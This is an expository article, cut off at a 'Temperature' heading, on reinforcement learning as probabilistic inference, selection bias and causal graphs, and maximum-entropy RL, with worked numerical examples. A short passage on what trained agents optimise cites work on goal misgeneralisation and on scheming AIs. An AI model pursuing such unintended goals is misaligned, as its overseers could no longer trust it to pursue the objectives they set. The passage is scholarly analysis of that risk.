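# Reward as a selection variable: reinforcement learning as probabilistic inference and what trained agents optimise

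## Background: rewards, policies, and reasoning from an assumed outcome

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act from a numerical score, called the reward, that it receives after its actions. Engineers have used it to build Go players and dispatch ride-hailing cars, and most leading AI models are trained partly with it. Reward is usually presented as the quantity to maximise, so good behaviour is whatever produces the most reward.

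*Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) sets up the mathematics another way. It turns reward into the probability of an event, assumes that the event happened, and works out which actions would probably have gone with it. Reward is then a kind of evidence. The assumed event has the same role as a selection variable in statistics, which determines which cases get into a dataset. This raises the question of whether being able to treat reward as something observed reveals what a trained agent wants. Answering it mostly takes elementary probability, plus some care with the word "optimise".

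### States, actions and rewards

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) uses the example of an engine whose owner decides each period whether to keep or replace it. The engine is in one of two *states*, good or worn. Keeping and replacing are the *actions*, and each brings a reward.

| State | Action | Reward | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| good | keep | 1 | good or worn, probability ½ each |
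| worn | keep | 0.2 | worn |
| good or worn | replace | −0.5 | good |

The only chance event is whether a good engine wears out. The expression $p(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$ denotes the probability of the next state given the current state and action. Earlier events don't affect this probability, so the owner needs to look only at the current state.

A *policy*, $\pi(a\mid s)$, is a rule, possibly random, for picking an action in each state. "Keep a good engine, replace a worn one" is a policy, and so is tossing a coin every period to decide. A *trajectory* is one complete run of states and actions, and the *return* is the sum of the rewards along it. Suppose the owner starts with a good engine, replaces it whenever it is worn, and stops after three periods. Half the time the engine wears out straight away, and the return is 1 − 0.5 + 1 = 1.5. A quarter of the time it wears out one period later,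 and the return is 1 + 1 − 0.5 = 1.5. In the remaining quarter it stays good throughout, and the return is 3. Weighting each return by its probability gives an expected return of 1.875.

Over three periods, never replacing an engine does better than replacing worn ones, with an expected return of 2. At four periods the order flips (2.31 for replacing worn engines, 2.30 for never replacing), and after that the gap widens, because a worn engine that is never replaced earns only 0.2 a period. So the best policy depends on how the return adds up the rewards as well as on the rewards themselves. Many formulations also discount later rewards. With no end date and Rawat's discount, which gives each period's reward 0.9 times the weight of the previous period's, replacing worn engines has an expected return of about 5.34 and never replacing them about 3.45. Levine leaves out discounting but notes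 that giving every step a fixed probability of ending the run restores it.

The standard goal of reinforcement learning is to find the policy with the highest expected return:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim p_\pi}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

Here $\tau$ is a trajectory, $T$ is the number of steps, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over trajectories, each weighted by its probability under the policy. That probability is a product:

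$$p_\pi(\tau)=p(s_1)\prod_{t}\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\;p(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$$

The agent controls only the factors marked $\pi$. The others describe how the world behaves and don't depend on the policy. For example, an owner can replace a worn engine but can't make a good one last longer.

### Conditioning and Bayes' rule

*Conditioning* means restricting a probability distribution to the cases in which some event holds, then rescaling what is left so that it sums to one. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell (2016), in *Causal Inference in Statistics*, illustrate this with a casino. A visitor hears a dealer shout "11!", and the only games that could produce the shout are craps and roulette, with equally many tables of each. In craps two dice come to 11 in one round out of 18. A roulette wheel has 38 equally likely outcomes, one of them 11. For 342 rounds of each game, the expected counts are whole numbers:

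| Game | "11" | Anything else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| craps | 19 | 323 | 342 |
| roulette | 9 | 333 | 342 |
| both | 28 | 656 | 684 |

Before the shout, the probability that the dealer is at a craps table is one half. Conditioning on the shout deletes the "anything else" column. That leaves 28 rounds, 19 of them craps, so the probability rises to 19/28, or about 0.68.

Bayes' rule does the same thing without the table:

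$$P(\text{craps}\mid 11)=\frac{P(11\mid \text{craps})\,P(\text{craps})}{P(11)}=\frac{\tfrac{1}{18}\times\tfrac12}{\tfrac{7}{171}}\approx 0.68$$

The rule lets the visitor calculate how likely it is that an 11 came from craps, using how often craps produces an 11, which is fixed by the rules of the game. The answer also depends on $P(\text{craps})$, the *prior*, which is the probability before the evidence comes in. If there were twice as many roulette tables as craps tables, the probability of craps after the same shout would be only 0.51.

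A visitor who only supposes an 11, and asks which game it would have come from, deletes the same column and gets the same 0.68 as one who heard a real shout. The answer then describes where an 11 would probably have come from if one came up, rather than expressing a belief about a particular dealer. Levine's model relies on an imagined observation of this kind.

### Reading a causal graph

A causal graph is a drawing of assumptions about what affects what. Each variable is a point, and an arrow runs from a cause to its effect. *Causal Inference in Clinical Research* (Bashir, Kebschull and colleagues, 2026) practically defines a cause as something that changes an outcome when somebody disturbs it. In one of its examples from dentistry, people with more bookshelves have less gum disease, but nobody thinks that buying a bookshelf would help. Income and education plausibly affect both, so the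 graph shows social position as a *common cause*, with arrows to bookshelves and to gum disease. Among people of the same social position, the link between bookshelves and gum disease should disappear.

An *intermediate step* lies between a cause and its effect. If social position affects gum disease only through what people know about oral hygiene, the arrows run from position to knowledge and from knowledge to disease. Among people with equal knowledge, social position then does not help predict who has the disease. Holding the middle variable fixed removes a dependence both for an intermediate step and for a common cause, if the unlisted influences on each variable are independent of one another.

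Conditioning on a *collider*, or common effect, has the opposite effect and can make its independent causes dependent. Poor plaque control and a faulty immune response can each cause gum disease. Suppose the two are unrelated in the population. A dentist who sees only patients with gum disease will still find them related, because when one of these patients has excellent plaque control, a faulty immune response becomes the likely cause.

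An example with two coins shows why. If you toss two fair coins many times and keep only the pairs with at least one head, three of the four equally likely results remain: head-head, head-tail and tail-head. Among the kept pairs, the second coin is heads two times in three. It is always heads when the first coin is tails, because pairs of tails were discarded, but only half the time when the first is heads. The first coin therefore carries information about the second, although neither affects the other and both coins are fair. According to *Causal Inference in Statistics*, people find this surprising because they tend to assume that a dependence must come from one variable causing the other or from a common cause.

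The filter need not be strict to make the coins dependent. In a variant from the same book, a bell rings whenever at least one coin lands heads, and an unreliable witness reports whether it rang. The witness always reports a ring when there was one, but also reports one half the time when the bell stayed silent. Keeping only the pairs for which the witness reports a ring therefore keeps every pair with a head and half the pairs with two tails. Among the kept pairs, the second coin has a two-thirds chance of heads if the first landed tails, and a one-half chance if the first landed heads. This dependence is weaker than under the strict rule. The softer filter is closer to Levine's assumed event, whose probability rises with reward instead of jumping from zero to one.

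### Entropy and KL divergence

Two measures from information theory come up constantly once policies are probability distributions. *Entropy* measures how uncertain a random quantity is. *Entropy in Science of Science* (2025) gives Claude Shannon's 1948 formula, in bits:

$$H(X)=-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i$$

A fair coin has an entropy of one bit, and a coin that always lands heads has none. Similarly, an engine owner's policy has one bit of entropy in each state if the owner tosses a fair coin to choose between keeping and replacing the engine, and zero if the owner follows a fixed rule. In the two-coin experiment, the entropy is 2 bits over all pairs and about 1.585 bits over the kept pairs.

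*KL divergence* (after Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler, who defined it in 1951) measures how far one distribution, $P$, is from another, $Q$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_i p_i\log\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

The divergence is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Let $P$ be the distribution over kept pairs of coins and $Q$ the distribution over all pairs. The filter raises each surviving pair's probability from 1/4 to 1/3, so the divergence of $P$ from $Q$ is $\log_2(4/3)$, about 0.415 bits. This equals $-\log_2(3/4)$, where 3/4 is the probability that a pair survives the filter. In general, when a filter either keeps or discards each case, the divergence of the filtered distribution from the original is minus the logarithm of the fraction kept, so a filter that keeps a smaller fraction moves the distribution further.

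Swapping the two distributions makes the divergence infinite, because a pair of tails has probability 1/4 among all pairs and zero among kept pairs. KL divergence is therefore not symmetric, and so not a distance in the strict sense, as *On choosing and bounding probability metrics* points out. The order matters when fitting an approximation $Q$ to a target $P$. With $P$ first, the divergence is infinite if $Q$ rules out something that $P$ allows, but can stay finite if $Q$ allows something that $P$ rules out. With $Q$ first, the two cases are swapped.

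### Three senses of "what an agent optimises"

The *training objective* is the quantity that the training procedure increases, typically expected return. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes training as a search over policies for one that collects high expected reward. The objective in this sense is not hidden, since the programmers chose the reward function or the data from which another program learned it. It is also distinct from what the programmers intended. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) considers the case where a designer has the preferences and a separate agent does the learning. A designer can easily write a reward function that fails to capture those preferences.

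An *as-if objective* is a reward function under which the observed behaviour would be optimal, or nearly so. It describes the behaviour from outside. Economists are used to working this way. Rawat remarks that the algorithm is given its reward function, while in economics an analyst has to recover utility from people's choices.

The two can differ. Suppose a program learns engine maintenance in a simulator where a warning light comes on exactly when the engine is worn. It learns to keep engines while the light is off and replace them when it is on. With Rawat's discount, the rewards in the engine table make this behaviour optimal, but so does a reward function that gives a point for replacing engines with lit warning lights and a point for keeping the rest. Data from the simulator cannot distinguish these reward functions, because both make the same action optimal in every situation that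 arises there. If the program is then installed in a workshop with faulty wiring and starts to throw out good engines, only the reward function about lights still fits its behaviour.

*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) points out that reward functions that differ only on states outside the training data assign the same rewards during training. *CoinRun* (2023) studies agents that act capably in new environments but earn little reward there. It calls the true reward the "intended objective" and the different reward that the agent appears to optimise the "behavioral objective".

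A *motivation*, which is a stronger notion than an as-if objective, is an outcome that the trained agent picks actions to bring about, including in situations unlike training. The maintenance program might have none. It could be just a two-line table (replace the engine if the light is on, keep it if the light is off), with no representation of engines, money or the future. A reward function would still describe its behaviour well. A different program could contain a model of how engines wear, predict the earnings from each action, and choose the action with the best forecast. Nobody could tell the two programs apart by watching them in the simulator. But in the workshop with the faulty wiring, the forecasting program would keep the good engines if it had some way other than the light to tell that they were good.

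Rawat distinguishes between training and deployment. During training, the program's parameters change in response to reward. In deployment, they usually stay fixed, and the program may receive no reward. Any motivation it has must by then be part of the program, and that motivation may or may not concern reward. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Scheming AIs* (2023), holds that goal-directed models trained by reinforcement learning do not necessarily have reward as their goal, so predicting a reward-seeking model is a substantive claim about what training produces. He still finds it natural to favour the hypothesis that such models learn goals close to reward.

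## Selection variables in statistics and causal graphs

A *selection variable*, written $S$, is a yes-or-no variable that determines whether a case enters a dataset. It depends on $x$, the quantities that researchers record about each case. Researchers see only cases with $S=1$, so their data follow $p(x\mid S=1)$ instead of the population distribution $p(x)$. *Recovering from Selection Bias in Causal and Statistical Inference* (Bareinboim, Tian and Pearl, 2014) gives the example of a study of how a training programme affects earnings. People with higher incomes report their earnings more often, so even a large sample overstates earnings.

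In a causal graph, the arrows run from the recorded quantities into $S$, which makes $S$ a collider. *Identifying Selections for Unsupervised Subtask Discovery* (Qiu, Zheng and Zhang, 2024) distinguishes this pattern from two others, the *confounder* (a common cause) and the intermediate variable. The examples below come from epidemiology and draw on *A Structural Approach to Selection Bias* (Hernán, Hernández-Díaz and Robins, 2004).

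| Third variable | Arrows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| confounder | A ← C → B | Smokers more often carry matches and more often get lung cancer |
| intermediate | A → M → B | Smoking causes heart disease, and doctors prescribe diuretics for heart disease |
| selection | A → S ← B | Two unrelated diseases each put people in hospital, and a study covers only hospital patients |

Imagining changes to the variables helps to tell the three apart. Taking away people's matches wouldn't stop them smoking, because changing a confounder's effects doesn't change the confounder. Preventing heart disease would reduce diuretic use. Admitting a healthy person to hospital would give them neither disease, because $S$ has no effect on the recorded quantities.

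### Hard and soft selection

Let $w(x)=P(S=1\mid x)$ be the probability that a case with recorded values $x$ gets into the data. Bayes' rule gives

$$p(x\mid S=1)=\frac{w(x)\,p(x)}{\sum_{x'}w(x')\,p(x')}$$

Selection is *hard* if $w$ is always 0 or 1, so each case is either included or excluded with certainty. *Sample Selection Bias*, an encyclopedia article, describes a 1977 study by Hausman and Wise of how education affects income, which sampled only people with incomes below $15,000. Selection is *soft* if some cases have a probability strictly between 0 and 1. For example, suppose half of all people are high earners, and high earners answer a survey with probability 0.8 and low earners with probability 0.2. Then 80% of respondents are high earners.

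Hard selection deletes some cases without changing the relative frequencies of the others, while soft selection changes relative frequencies, here from 1:1 to 4:1. The resulting distribution depends only on the ratios between the values of $w$, so response rates of 0.4 and 0.1 would produce fewer answers but the same distribution.

Researchers who know $w$ can undo soft selection by weighting each observation by $1/w$, which statisticians call *inverse probability weighting*. Out of 100 answers, the 80 from high earners represent 80/0.8 = 100 people and the 20 from low earners represent 20/0.2 = 100, which restores the even split. In an example from Hernán and colleagues, three of four similar women drop out of a study, and the one who remains gets a weight of 4. The method works only if every selection probability is above zero. For example, if a sample includes only people with incomes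 below $15,000, no weighting can show how education affects incomes above that.

Whether selection is hard or soft depends on what researchers record. If each person in the survey spun a wheel and answered only if it stopped below their response rate, a researcher who recorded the spins as well as the incomes would see a hard rule.

### Selection bias

*Selection bias* is the error that comes from treating selected data as if they described the whole population. James Heckman's 1977 working paper *Sample Selection Bias As a Specification Error*, published in *Econometrica* in 1979, analysed it for wages. Economists see market wages only for women who have jobs, and a woman tends to take a job if she is more productive in the market than at home. Analysts can also introduce this bias themselves, for example by studying only families that stay together.

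Write a woman's wage as $x\beta+u$, where $x\beta$ is the part that her measured characteristics explain and $u$ is the rest. She works if $z\gamma+v>0$, where $z$ contains measured influences on working, such as having children, and $v$ contains the unmeasured ones. The average wage among women who work is then

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{wage}\mid x,z,\text{works}]=x\beta+\mathbb{E}[u\mid v>-z\gamma]$$

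If $u$ and $v$ are independent, the last term is zero and an ordinary regression on working women estimates $\beta$ correctly. Otherwise the term generally varies with $z$, and a regression that omits it can attribute its effect to the wrong variable. For example, having children may seem to affect wages when it only affects whether a woman works.

Heckman corrects for selection by estimating the missing term and adding it to the regression. If $u$ and $v$ are jointly normal, the term is a constant times $\lambda$, the average of $v$ among women who work, measured in standard deviations. When 90% of women with given characteristics work, $\lambda$ is about 0.20. It is 0.80 when half of them work and 1.75 when only 10% do, because women who work when few similar women do must have unusually strong unmeasured reasons. The analyst estimates each woman's probability of working, computes $\lambda$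 from it, and includes $\lambda$ in the wage regression. This requires some data on women who don't work and relies on the normality assumption. In a 1967 survey of women aged 30 to 44, Heckman found that selection bias mattered for estimates of how much women work, but found little sign of it in estimates of their hourly wages.

Hernán and colleagues argued that many apparently separate biases in epidemiology, such as volunteer bias, nonresponse bias and healthy-worker bias, share one structure. Each involves conditioning on a common effect of two variables. One variable is the exposure or a cause of the exposure, and the other is the outcome or a cause of the outcome.

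Randomised trials can have this structure too. Suppose researchers randomly assign an HIV treatment that does nothing to prevent AIDS. Side effects drive some treated patients out of the trial, and severe immune damage drives out patients in both groups. A treated patient who stays despite side effects is less likely to have severe immune damage, so among the patients who stay, the treated ones develop AIDS less often and the treatment looks protective. Weighting can correct this if the researchers have recorded everything that predicts both dropping out and developing AIDS, but they can't test whether they have.

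Researchers avoid the bias from volunteering if they recruit volunteers before randomising them, because the treatment then can't affect who joins.

### When the original distribution is recoverable

Heckman assumed a particular form for the distribution, and weighting requires selection probabilities. Bareinboim and colleagues asked what researchers can recover if they know only the causal graph, including the arrows into $S$. They call $P(y\mid x)$ *recoverable* if the graph and the selected data together determine it. Formally, if two distributions fit the graph and assign the same positive probability to every combination of values of the recorded variables given $S=1$, they must also have the same $P(y\mid x)$.

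They prove that $P(y\mid x)$ is recoverable without outside data if and only if the graph implies that $Y$ is independent of $S$ given $X$. In other words, once $X$ is known, whether a case got into the data must give no further information about $Y$.

Let $X$ be whether a person took the training programme and $Y$ whether they are a high earner. Suppose interviewers contact every trainee but only one in ten other people, and everyone they contact answers. The arrows are $X\to Y$ and $X\to S$. Among both trainees and non-trainees, the share of high earners is the same in the data as in the population, so $P(y\mid x)$ is recoverable and equals $P(y\mid x,S=1)$. The share of people who took the training is not recoverable, because trainees are overrepresented in the data.

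Now suppose that earnings affect who answers, so the arrows are $X\to Y\to S$. If half of the trainees are high earners, and high earners answer at a rate of 0.8 and the others at 0.2, then 80% of the trainees in the data will be high earners. The same data would result if 80% of all trainees were high earners and everyone answered at the same rate. $P(y\mid x)$ therefore cannot be recovered from the data, whatever the sample size or statistical technique.

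Trainees and non-trainees can still be compared accurately using the *odds ratio*, which is one group's odds of being a high earner divided by the other's. The odds are the number of high earners divided by the number of low earners. They are four times too large in both groups, so the error cancels in the ratio. This makes the odds ratio useful in case-control studies, where researchers deliberately recruit people who have a disease at a higher rate than people who don't.

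Outside data can rescue the rest. Suppose older people earn more and also answer surveys more often, but earnings have no separate effect on answering. Among people of the same age and training, $S$ then carries no information about earnings. Writing $c$ for age, researchers can combine the survey with population figures on the ages of trainees and non-trainees:

$$P(y\mid x)=\sum_c P(y\mid x,c,S=1)\,P(c\mid x)$$

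The discussion so far concerns a conditional probability in the population, which is a causal effect only if nothing confounds $X$ and $Y$. *Regression-Based Estimation of Causal Effects in the Presence of Selection Bias* (2025) gives assumptions under which researchers can correct for selection and confounding together.

### Detecting selection from the surviving cases

Recoverability analysis assumes that the causal graph is given. Detecting selection from the data is a different problem, which Bareinboim and colleagues consider rarely solvable. Dependence between two recorded quantities could result from selection, a direct effect or a common cause.

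A third recorded quantity can break the tie. Suppose somebody tosses two fair coins and then lays down a third so that it matches the second nine times in ten. They keep only the triples in which the first or the third coin shows heads. Compare this with a setup that has no selection, where they lay the third coin heads up whenever either of the first two is heads. In both setups the first and third coins are dependent. The second coin shows the difference:

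| Probability that the first coin is heads | Second coin heads | Second coin tails |
|---|---|---|
| selection, all kept triples | 0.53 | 0.91 |
| selection, third coin heads | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| direct effect, all triples | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| direct effect, third coin heads | 0.5 | 1 |

Under selection, the first two coins are dependent, but they are independent among triples in which the third coin landed the same way. (If the third coin is tails, the first is always heads.) With a direct effect, the first two coins are independent overall but dependent among triples with the same third result, because the third coin is a collider between them.

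Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting and Identifying Selection Structure in Sequential Data*, turned this asymmetry into a general test for sequences. They proved that, with enough data, it identifies every pair of variables that jointly influence a selection variable and every direct effect, whatever the form of the distributions. Several conditions must hold:

- Later items in the sequence never influence earlier ones.
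- No hidden common causes are at work.
- Every independence in the data comes from the structure of the graph and not from a numerical coincidence.
- In each selected pair, the later item also has a link to the item just before it, which can't be the other member of the pair. This neighbour does the job of the second coin.
- The links around the pair are sparse enough for the test to isolate one path. For instance, the earlier member can't also have a link to the item just after the later member.

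A second theorem allows hidden common causes but restricts the graph further, for example by ruling out pairs that have both a hidden common cause and a shared selection variable. Neither theorem covers selection on a single item, because Zheng and colleagues assume every selection variable has at least two recorded causes.

In simulations with 8 to 20 variables and 10,000 surviving cases, the method found the selected pairs when the conditions held and did worse when they didn't. Zheng and colleagues also ran it on recordings of music, reasoning that a composer selects combinations of notes that serve an artistic goal. In the guitar solo of *Hotel California*, it identified the first and fifth bars as a selected pair, which fits a chord progression common in flamenco. The music results are weaker evidence than the simulations because no record exists of what the composers rejected.

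Without a time order, researchers can use an older algorithm, Fast Causal Inference, which allows for both selection and hidden common causes. *Latent Variable Causal Discovery under Selection Bias* (2025) notes that the algorithm already extracts all the information that independence tests alone can provide, but that this leaves too much of the hidden structure undetermined.

### Absorbing selection into an ordinary causal model

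Sometimes the details of selection don't matter. Chen, Zoeter and Mooij (2024), in *Foundations of Structural Causal Models with Latent Selection*, consider a mechanic who sees only cars that have failed to start. A car starts if its battery is charged and its starter works. Suppose each is faulty in 10% of cars, independently. Then 19% of all cars fail to start, and 9% of all cars have only a faulty battery. Charging the battery starts 9/19, or about 47%, of the mechanic's cars. A model of all cars would predict 90%, the share with a working starter.

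The mechanic can get the right answer from a model that leaves out selection. Chen and colleagues construct this model by keeping the mechanism the same (a car needs both parts) and replacing the probabilities of the background causes with their probabilities given that the car failed. Battery faults and starter faults, which were independent, are now dependent, and the graph shows this with a double-headed arrow between them. The same arrow can also stand for a hidden common cause, so the simpler model doesn't show where the dependence came from. Zheng and colleagues try to identify its source.

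The new model can fail when a cause of selection is changed before the selection happens. Of the cars that failed, 47% would have started if their batteries had been charged at the time, and the model gets this right. But if somebody had charged every battery beforehand, only cars with faulty starters would have reached the mechanic, and the share that started with a charged battery would be zero rather than 47%. Chen and colleagues prove that, in general, no ordinary causal model can reproduce the results of intervening before selection in this way.

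### Selection combined with interventions

The order also matters when learning a causal graph from experiments. *When Selection Meets Intervention* (2025) gives the example of a trial for Alzheimer's patients that measures blood glucose and hearing. In the population, both scores are spread evenly between 1 and 2. Neither affects the other, but both contribute to the disease. Only people whose scores add up to at least 3 enter the trial. The treatment then lowers glucose by 0.5.

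Treatment doesn't affect hearing, so hearing scores have the same distribution in the treated and untreated groups, but the relation between hearing and glucose scores differs. An untreated patient with a glucose score of 1.4 needed a hearing score of at least 1.6 to qualify. A treated patient with the same glucose score had a score of 1.9 at selection, so their hearing score can be as low as 1.1. Standard algorithms would wrongly infer from this pattern that hearing affects glucose. Adding $S$ to the usual graph doesn't help, because the graph then describes people who get the treatment before selection. The paper's solution is to give each affected variable two copies, one from before the treatment, which determines selection, and one from after it, which researchers observe.

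In other experiments, selection comes after the intervention. Luo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Characterization and Learning of Causal Graphs with Latent Confounders and Post-treatment Selection*, mention gene experiments that keep only the altered cells that pass quality control, and trial analyses that include only patients who attended more than 80% of their scheduled visits. If the glucose trial worked this way, treated people would need better hearing scores to reach a total of 3, so the distribution of hearing would shift. At a glucose score of 1.4, everyone in the data would have a hearing score of at least 1.6, treated or not. We would expect the same pattern if glucose really affected hearing.

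A second experiment can distinguish the two explanations. If glucose affects hearing and there is no selection, changing people's hearing does not change their glucose. Under selection, changing either score shifts the distribution of the other among the people who remain. Luo and colleagues show that if there are also hidden common causes, researchers may have to intervene on a third variable too.

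## Levine's model: reward as the probability of an event assumed true

The event that Levine assumes is an effect of a state and an action, just as a selection variable is an effect of other variables in its graph, but nobody measures the event. The derivation is simplest in a deterministic environment, where a given state and action always lead to the same next state. With chance events, the same steps produce overoptimistic behaviour.

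### Adding reward to the graph

The graph starts as a chain. Each state and action have arrows to the next state, so the graph describes what can happen but contains nothing about which outcomes are good. For every time step, Levine adds a yes-or-no *optimality variable*, $O_t$, and defines

$$p(O_t=1\mid s_t,a_t)=\exp\big(r(s_t,a_t)\big)$$

$O_t$ is certain to be true when the reward is 0, has a probability of 0.37 when the reward is −1, and 0.14 when it is −2. Levine reads $O_t=1$ as "step $t$ is optimal". The word "optimal" is a little misleading, and "successful" would be closer, because a poor action sometimes counts as optimal and the best available action sometimes doesn't.

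The exponential looks arbitrary, as Levine admits, but it has a purpose. Rewards add up along a trajectory, while the probabilities of separate successes multiply. Since $e^{r_1}\times e^{r_2}=e^{r_1+r_2}$, the probability that every step of a given trajectory succeeds is the exponential of its return. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of a trajectory $\tau$ on the assumption that every step succeeded:

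$$p(\tau\mid O_{1:T}=1)\;\propto\;\Big[p(s_1)\prod_{t}p(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)\Big]\exp\Big(\sum_{t}r(s_t,a_t)\Big)$$

The bracket is the trajectory's probability under the dynamics. Strictly, the formula also needs an *action prior*, the distribution over actions before any conditioning on reward. Levine makes it uniform, so it contributes the same factor to every trajectory and drops out. (The reward function can absorb any other prior.)

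In a deterministic environment with a known starting state, the bracket is 1 for trajectories that can happen and 0 for those that can't. Each possible trajectory therefore has a probability proportional to the exponential of its return. The most probable trajectory is the one with the highest return, so finding it is a standard planning problem.

For a one-step example, take three actions with rewards 0, −1 and −2. Their success probabilities are 1, 0.368 and 0.135, which add up to 1.503. Dividing by this total gives the probability of each action given success:

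| Reward | Probability of success | Probability of the action given success |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.665 |
| −1 | 0.368 | 0.245 |
| −2 | 0.135 | 0.090 |

If a large crowd chose among the three actions at random, about half of the choices would succeed (1.503/3), and 66.5% of the successful ones would be the first action. The inferred policy chooses each action in proportion to its share of these successes, so it chooses the worst action 9% of the time, whereas a reward-maximising policy would never choose it.

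### Working backwards from the last step

With more than one step, an action's probability depends on what can follow it. Rawat's engine becomes deterministic if a good engine always wears out after one period of use. The rewards need adjusting too. Keeping a good engine earns 1, and $e^1$ is 2.72, which can't be a probability. Rewards in Levine's definition must therefore be zero or negative. Subtracting 1 from every reward fixes this: keeping a good engine now earns 0, keeping a worn one −0.8 and replacing either −1.5. As long as rewards have an upper limit, a shift like this is always available, and it changes nothing, because every run has the same number of steps and so every return falls by the same amount. (If the owner could end a run early, subtracting a constant from each step would make short runs look better.)

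An owner with a worn engine and two periods to go has four possible trajectories:

| First action | Second action | Return | exp(return) | Probability given success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| keep | keep | −1.6 | 0.202 | 0.351 |
| keep | replace | −2.3 | 0.100 | 0.174 |
| replace | keep | −1.5 | 0.223 | 0.388 |
| replace | replace | −3.0 | 0.050 | 0.087 |

The best trajectory is also the most probable, and it starts by replacing the engine. But the most probable first action is to keep the engine, with a probability of 0.351 + 0.174 = 0.525. This is because an action's probability is the sum of the probabilities of all the trajectories that begin with it. The worse of the two trajectories that begin by keeping the engine is still tolerable, while replacing the engine twice in a row is very wasteful.

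Listing trajectories soon becomes hopeless, since 50 periods with two actions each allow about $10^{15}$ of them. Levine instead uses *backward messages*, a standard technique for hidden Markov models, which infer a sequence of unseen states from observations. The message $\beta_t(s,a)$ is the probability that every step from $t$ to the end succeeds if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ at time $t$. At the last step it is just $\exp(r(s,a))$. At earlier steps it is the probability of succeeding now times the probability of succeeding from the next state, $s'$, onwards:

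$$\beta_t(s,a)=\exp\big(r(s,a)\big)\,\beta_{t+1}(s')\qquad\qquad \beta_t(s)=\sum_a p(a\mid s)\,\beta_t(s,a)$$

The message $\beta_t(s)$ averages over actions, using the action prior. Bayes' rule then gives the policy:

$$p(a\mid s,\,O_{t:T}=1)=\frac{\beta_t(s,a)\,p(a\mid s)}{\beta_t(s)}$$

Success at earlier steps doesn't appear in this formula, because only the current state matters.

### Soft value functions

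Taking logarithms connects the messages to standard reinforcement learning. Write $Q_t(s,a)=\log\beta_t(s,a)$ and $V_t(s)=\log\beta_t(s)$. Levine also drops the constant factor for the uniform prior, which replaces the average over actions with a sum. When every state offers the same number of actions, this raises all the values at a given step equally and leaves the policy unchanged. The result is

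$$Q_t(s,a)=r(s,a)+V_{t+1}(s')\qquad V_t(s)=\log\sum_a\exp Q_t(s,a)\qquad \pi_t(a\mid s)=\exp\big(Q_t(s,a)-V_t(s)\big)$$

Most reinforcement learning algorithms estimate very similar quantities. The ordinary *value function* $V(s)$ is the highest expected return from state $s$, and $Q(s,a)$ is the highest expected return after taking action $a$ there. In a deterministic environment, these obey the *Bellman equation*, in which $Q$ is the immediate reward plus the value of the next state, and $V$ is the maximum of $Q$ over actions. Levine's version differs only in replacing the maximum with the logarithm of a sum of exponentials.

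This operation is a "soft" maximum. For two actions with values 0 and −10, it gives 0.00005, almost equal to the maximum of 0. For two actions with value 0, it gives 0.69. A state therefore has a higher soft value when it offers several good actions than when it offers only one.

In the engine example, a good engine has a soft value of $\log(e^{0}+e^{-1.5})=0.201$ in the last period, and a worn one has a soft value of $\log(e^{-0.8}+e^{-1.5})=-0.397$. One period earlier, keeping a worn engine has a $Q$ of −0.8 − 0.397 = −1.197, and replacing it has a $Q$ of −1.5 + 0.201 = −1.299. The soft maximum of the two is −0.553, so the policy keeps the engine with probability $\exp(-1.197+0.553)=0.525$, which matches the result from the list of trajectories. For 50 periods, this method needs only 200 values of $Q$, one for each combination of state, action and period.

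### The objective behind the inferred policy

The policy in the engine example doesn't maximise expected return. Replacing the engine and then keeping it earns −1.5, while starting by keeping it earns at most −1.6. Levine compares two distributions over trajectories to find which objective the policy does optimise.

One is the distribution given success, $p^*(\tau)=\exp(R(\tau))/Z$, where $R(\tau)$ is the return and $Z$ is the sum of $\exp(R)$ over all possible trajectories. The other is the distribution that results from following some policy $\pi$. In a deterministic environment, it is the product of the policy's probabilities for each action taken. The KL divergence between them is

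$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_\pi\,\|\,p^*)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim p_\pi}\Big[\sum_t\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)-\sum_t r(s_t,a_t)+\log Z\Big]$$

The average of $-\log\pi(a\mid s)$ over actions is the policy's entropy in state $s$, written $\mathcal{H}(\pi(\cdot\mid s))$. Rearranging gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim p_\pi}\Big[\sum_t r(s_t,a_t)+\mathcal{H}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t)\big)\Big]=\log Z-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_\pi\,\|\,p^*)$$

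Since $Z$ doesn't depend on the policy, minimising the divergence of the policy's trajectories from the distribution given success is the same as maximising expected reward plus entropy. Exact inference reduces the divergence to zero, so the highest achievable total is $\log Z$, which is also the soft value of the starting state. Learning with this objective is called *maximum-entropy reinforcement learning*.

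The three-action example confirms this. The inferred policy has an expected reward of −0.4248 and an entropy of 0.8324, using natural logarithms, for a total of about 0.408, the logarithm of 1.503. Always choosing the best action makes both terms, and their total, 0. Choosing uniformly gives an expected reward of −1 and an entropy of 1.099, for a total of 0.099.

In the engine example, keeping the worn engine lowers expected reward over the two periods by about 0.06, if the policy then behaves as inferred. But it leads to a state where the next choice has an entropy of 0.64, compared with 0.48 with a new engine. The gain in entropy is larger than the loss in reward, so the objective favours both acting randomly now and reaching states where the policy will act randomly later.

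This sets it apart from two similar techniques that Levine discusses. *Entropy regularisation*, common in algorithms that adjust a policy directly, raises the policy's entropy in the states it visits but doesn't steer it towards states where entropy is high. *Boltzmann exploration* chooses actions with probabilities proportional to $\exp(Q)$, but calculates $Q$ with the ordinary maximum. For the worn engine, this gives $Q$ values of −1.6 for keeping and −1.5 for replacing. Boltzmann exploration therefore keeps the engine with probability 0.475, compared with 0.525 for the maximum-entropy policy.

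Randomness in a policy can be useful for later training. Levine describes a simulated four-legged robot that Tuomas Haarnoja and colleagues rewarded for speed in any direction. A policy trained only to maximise reward runs in some arbitrary direction. The optimal maximum-entropy policy runs in all directions with equal probability, which makes it a better starting point for learning a specific task, such as running to a particular place.

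### Temperature
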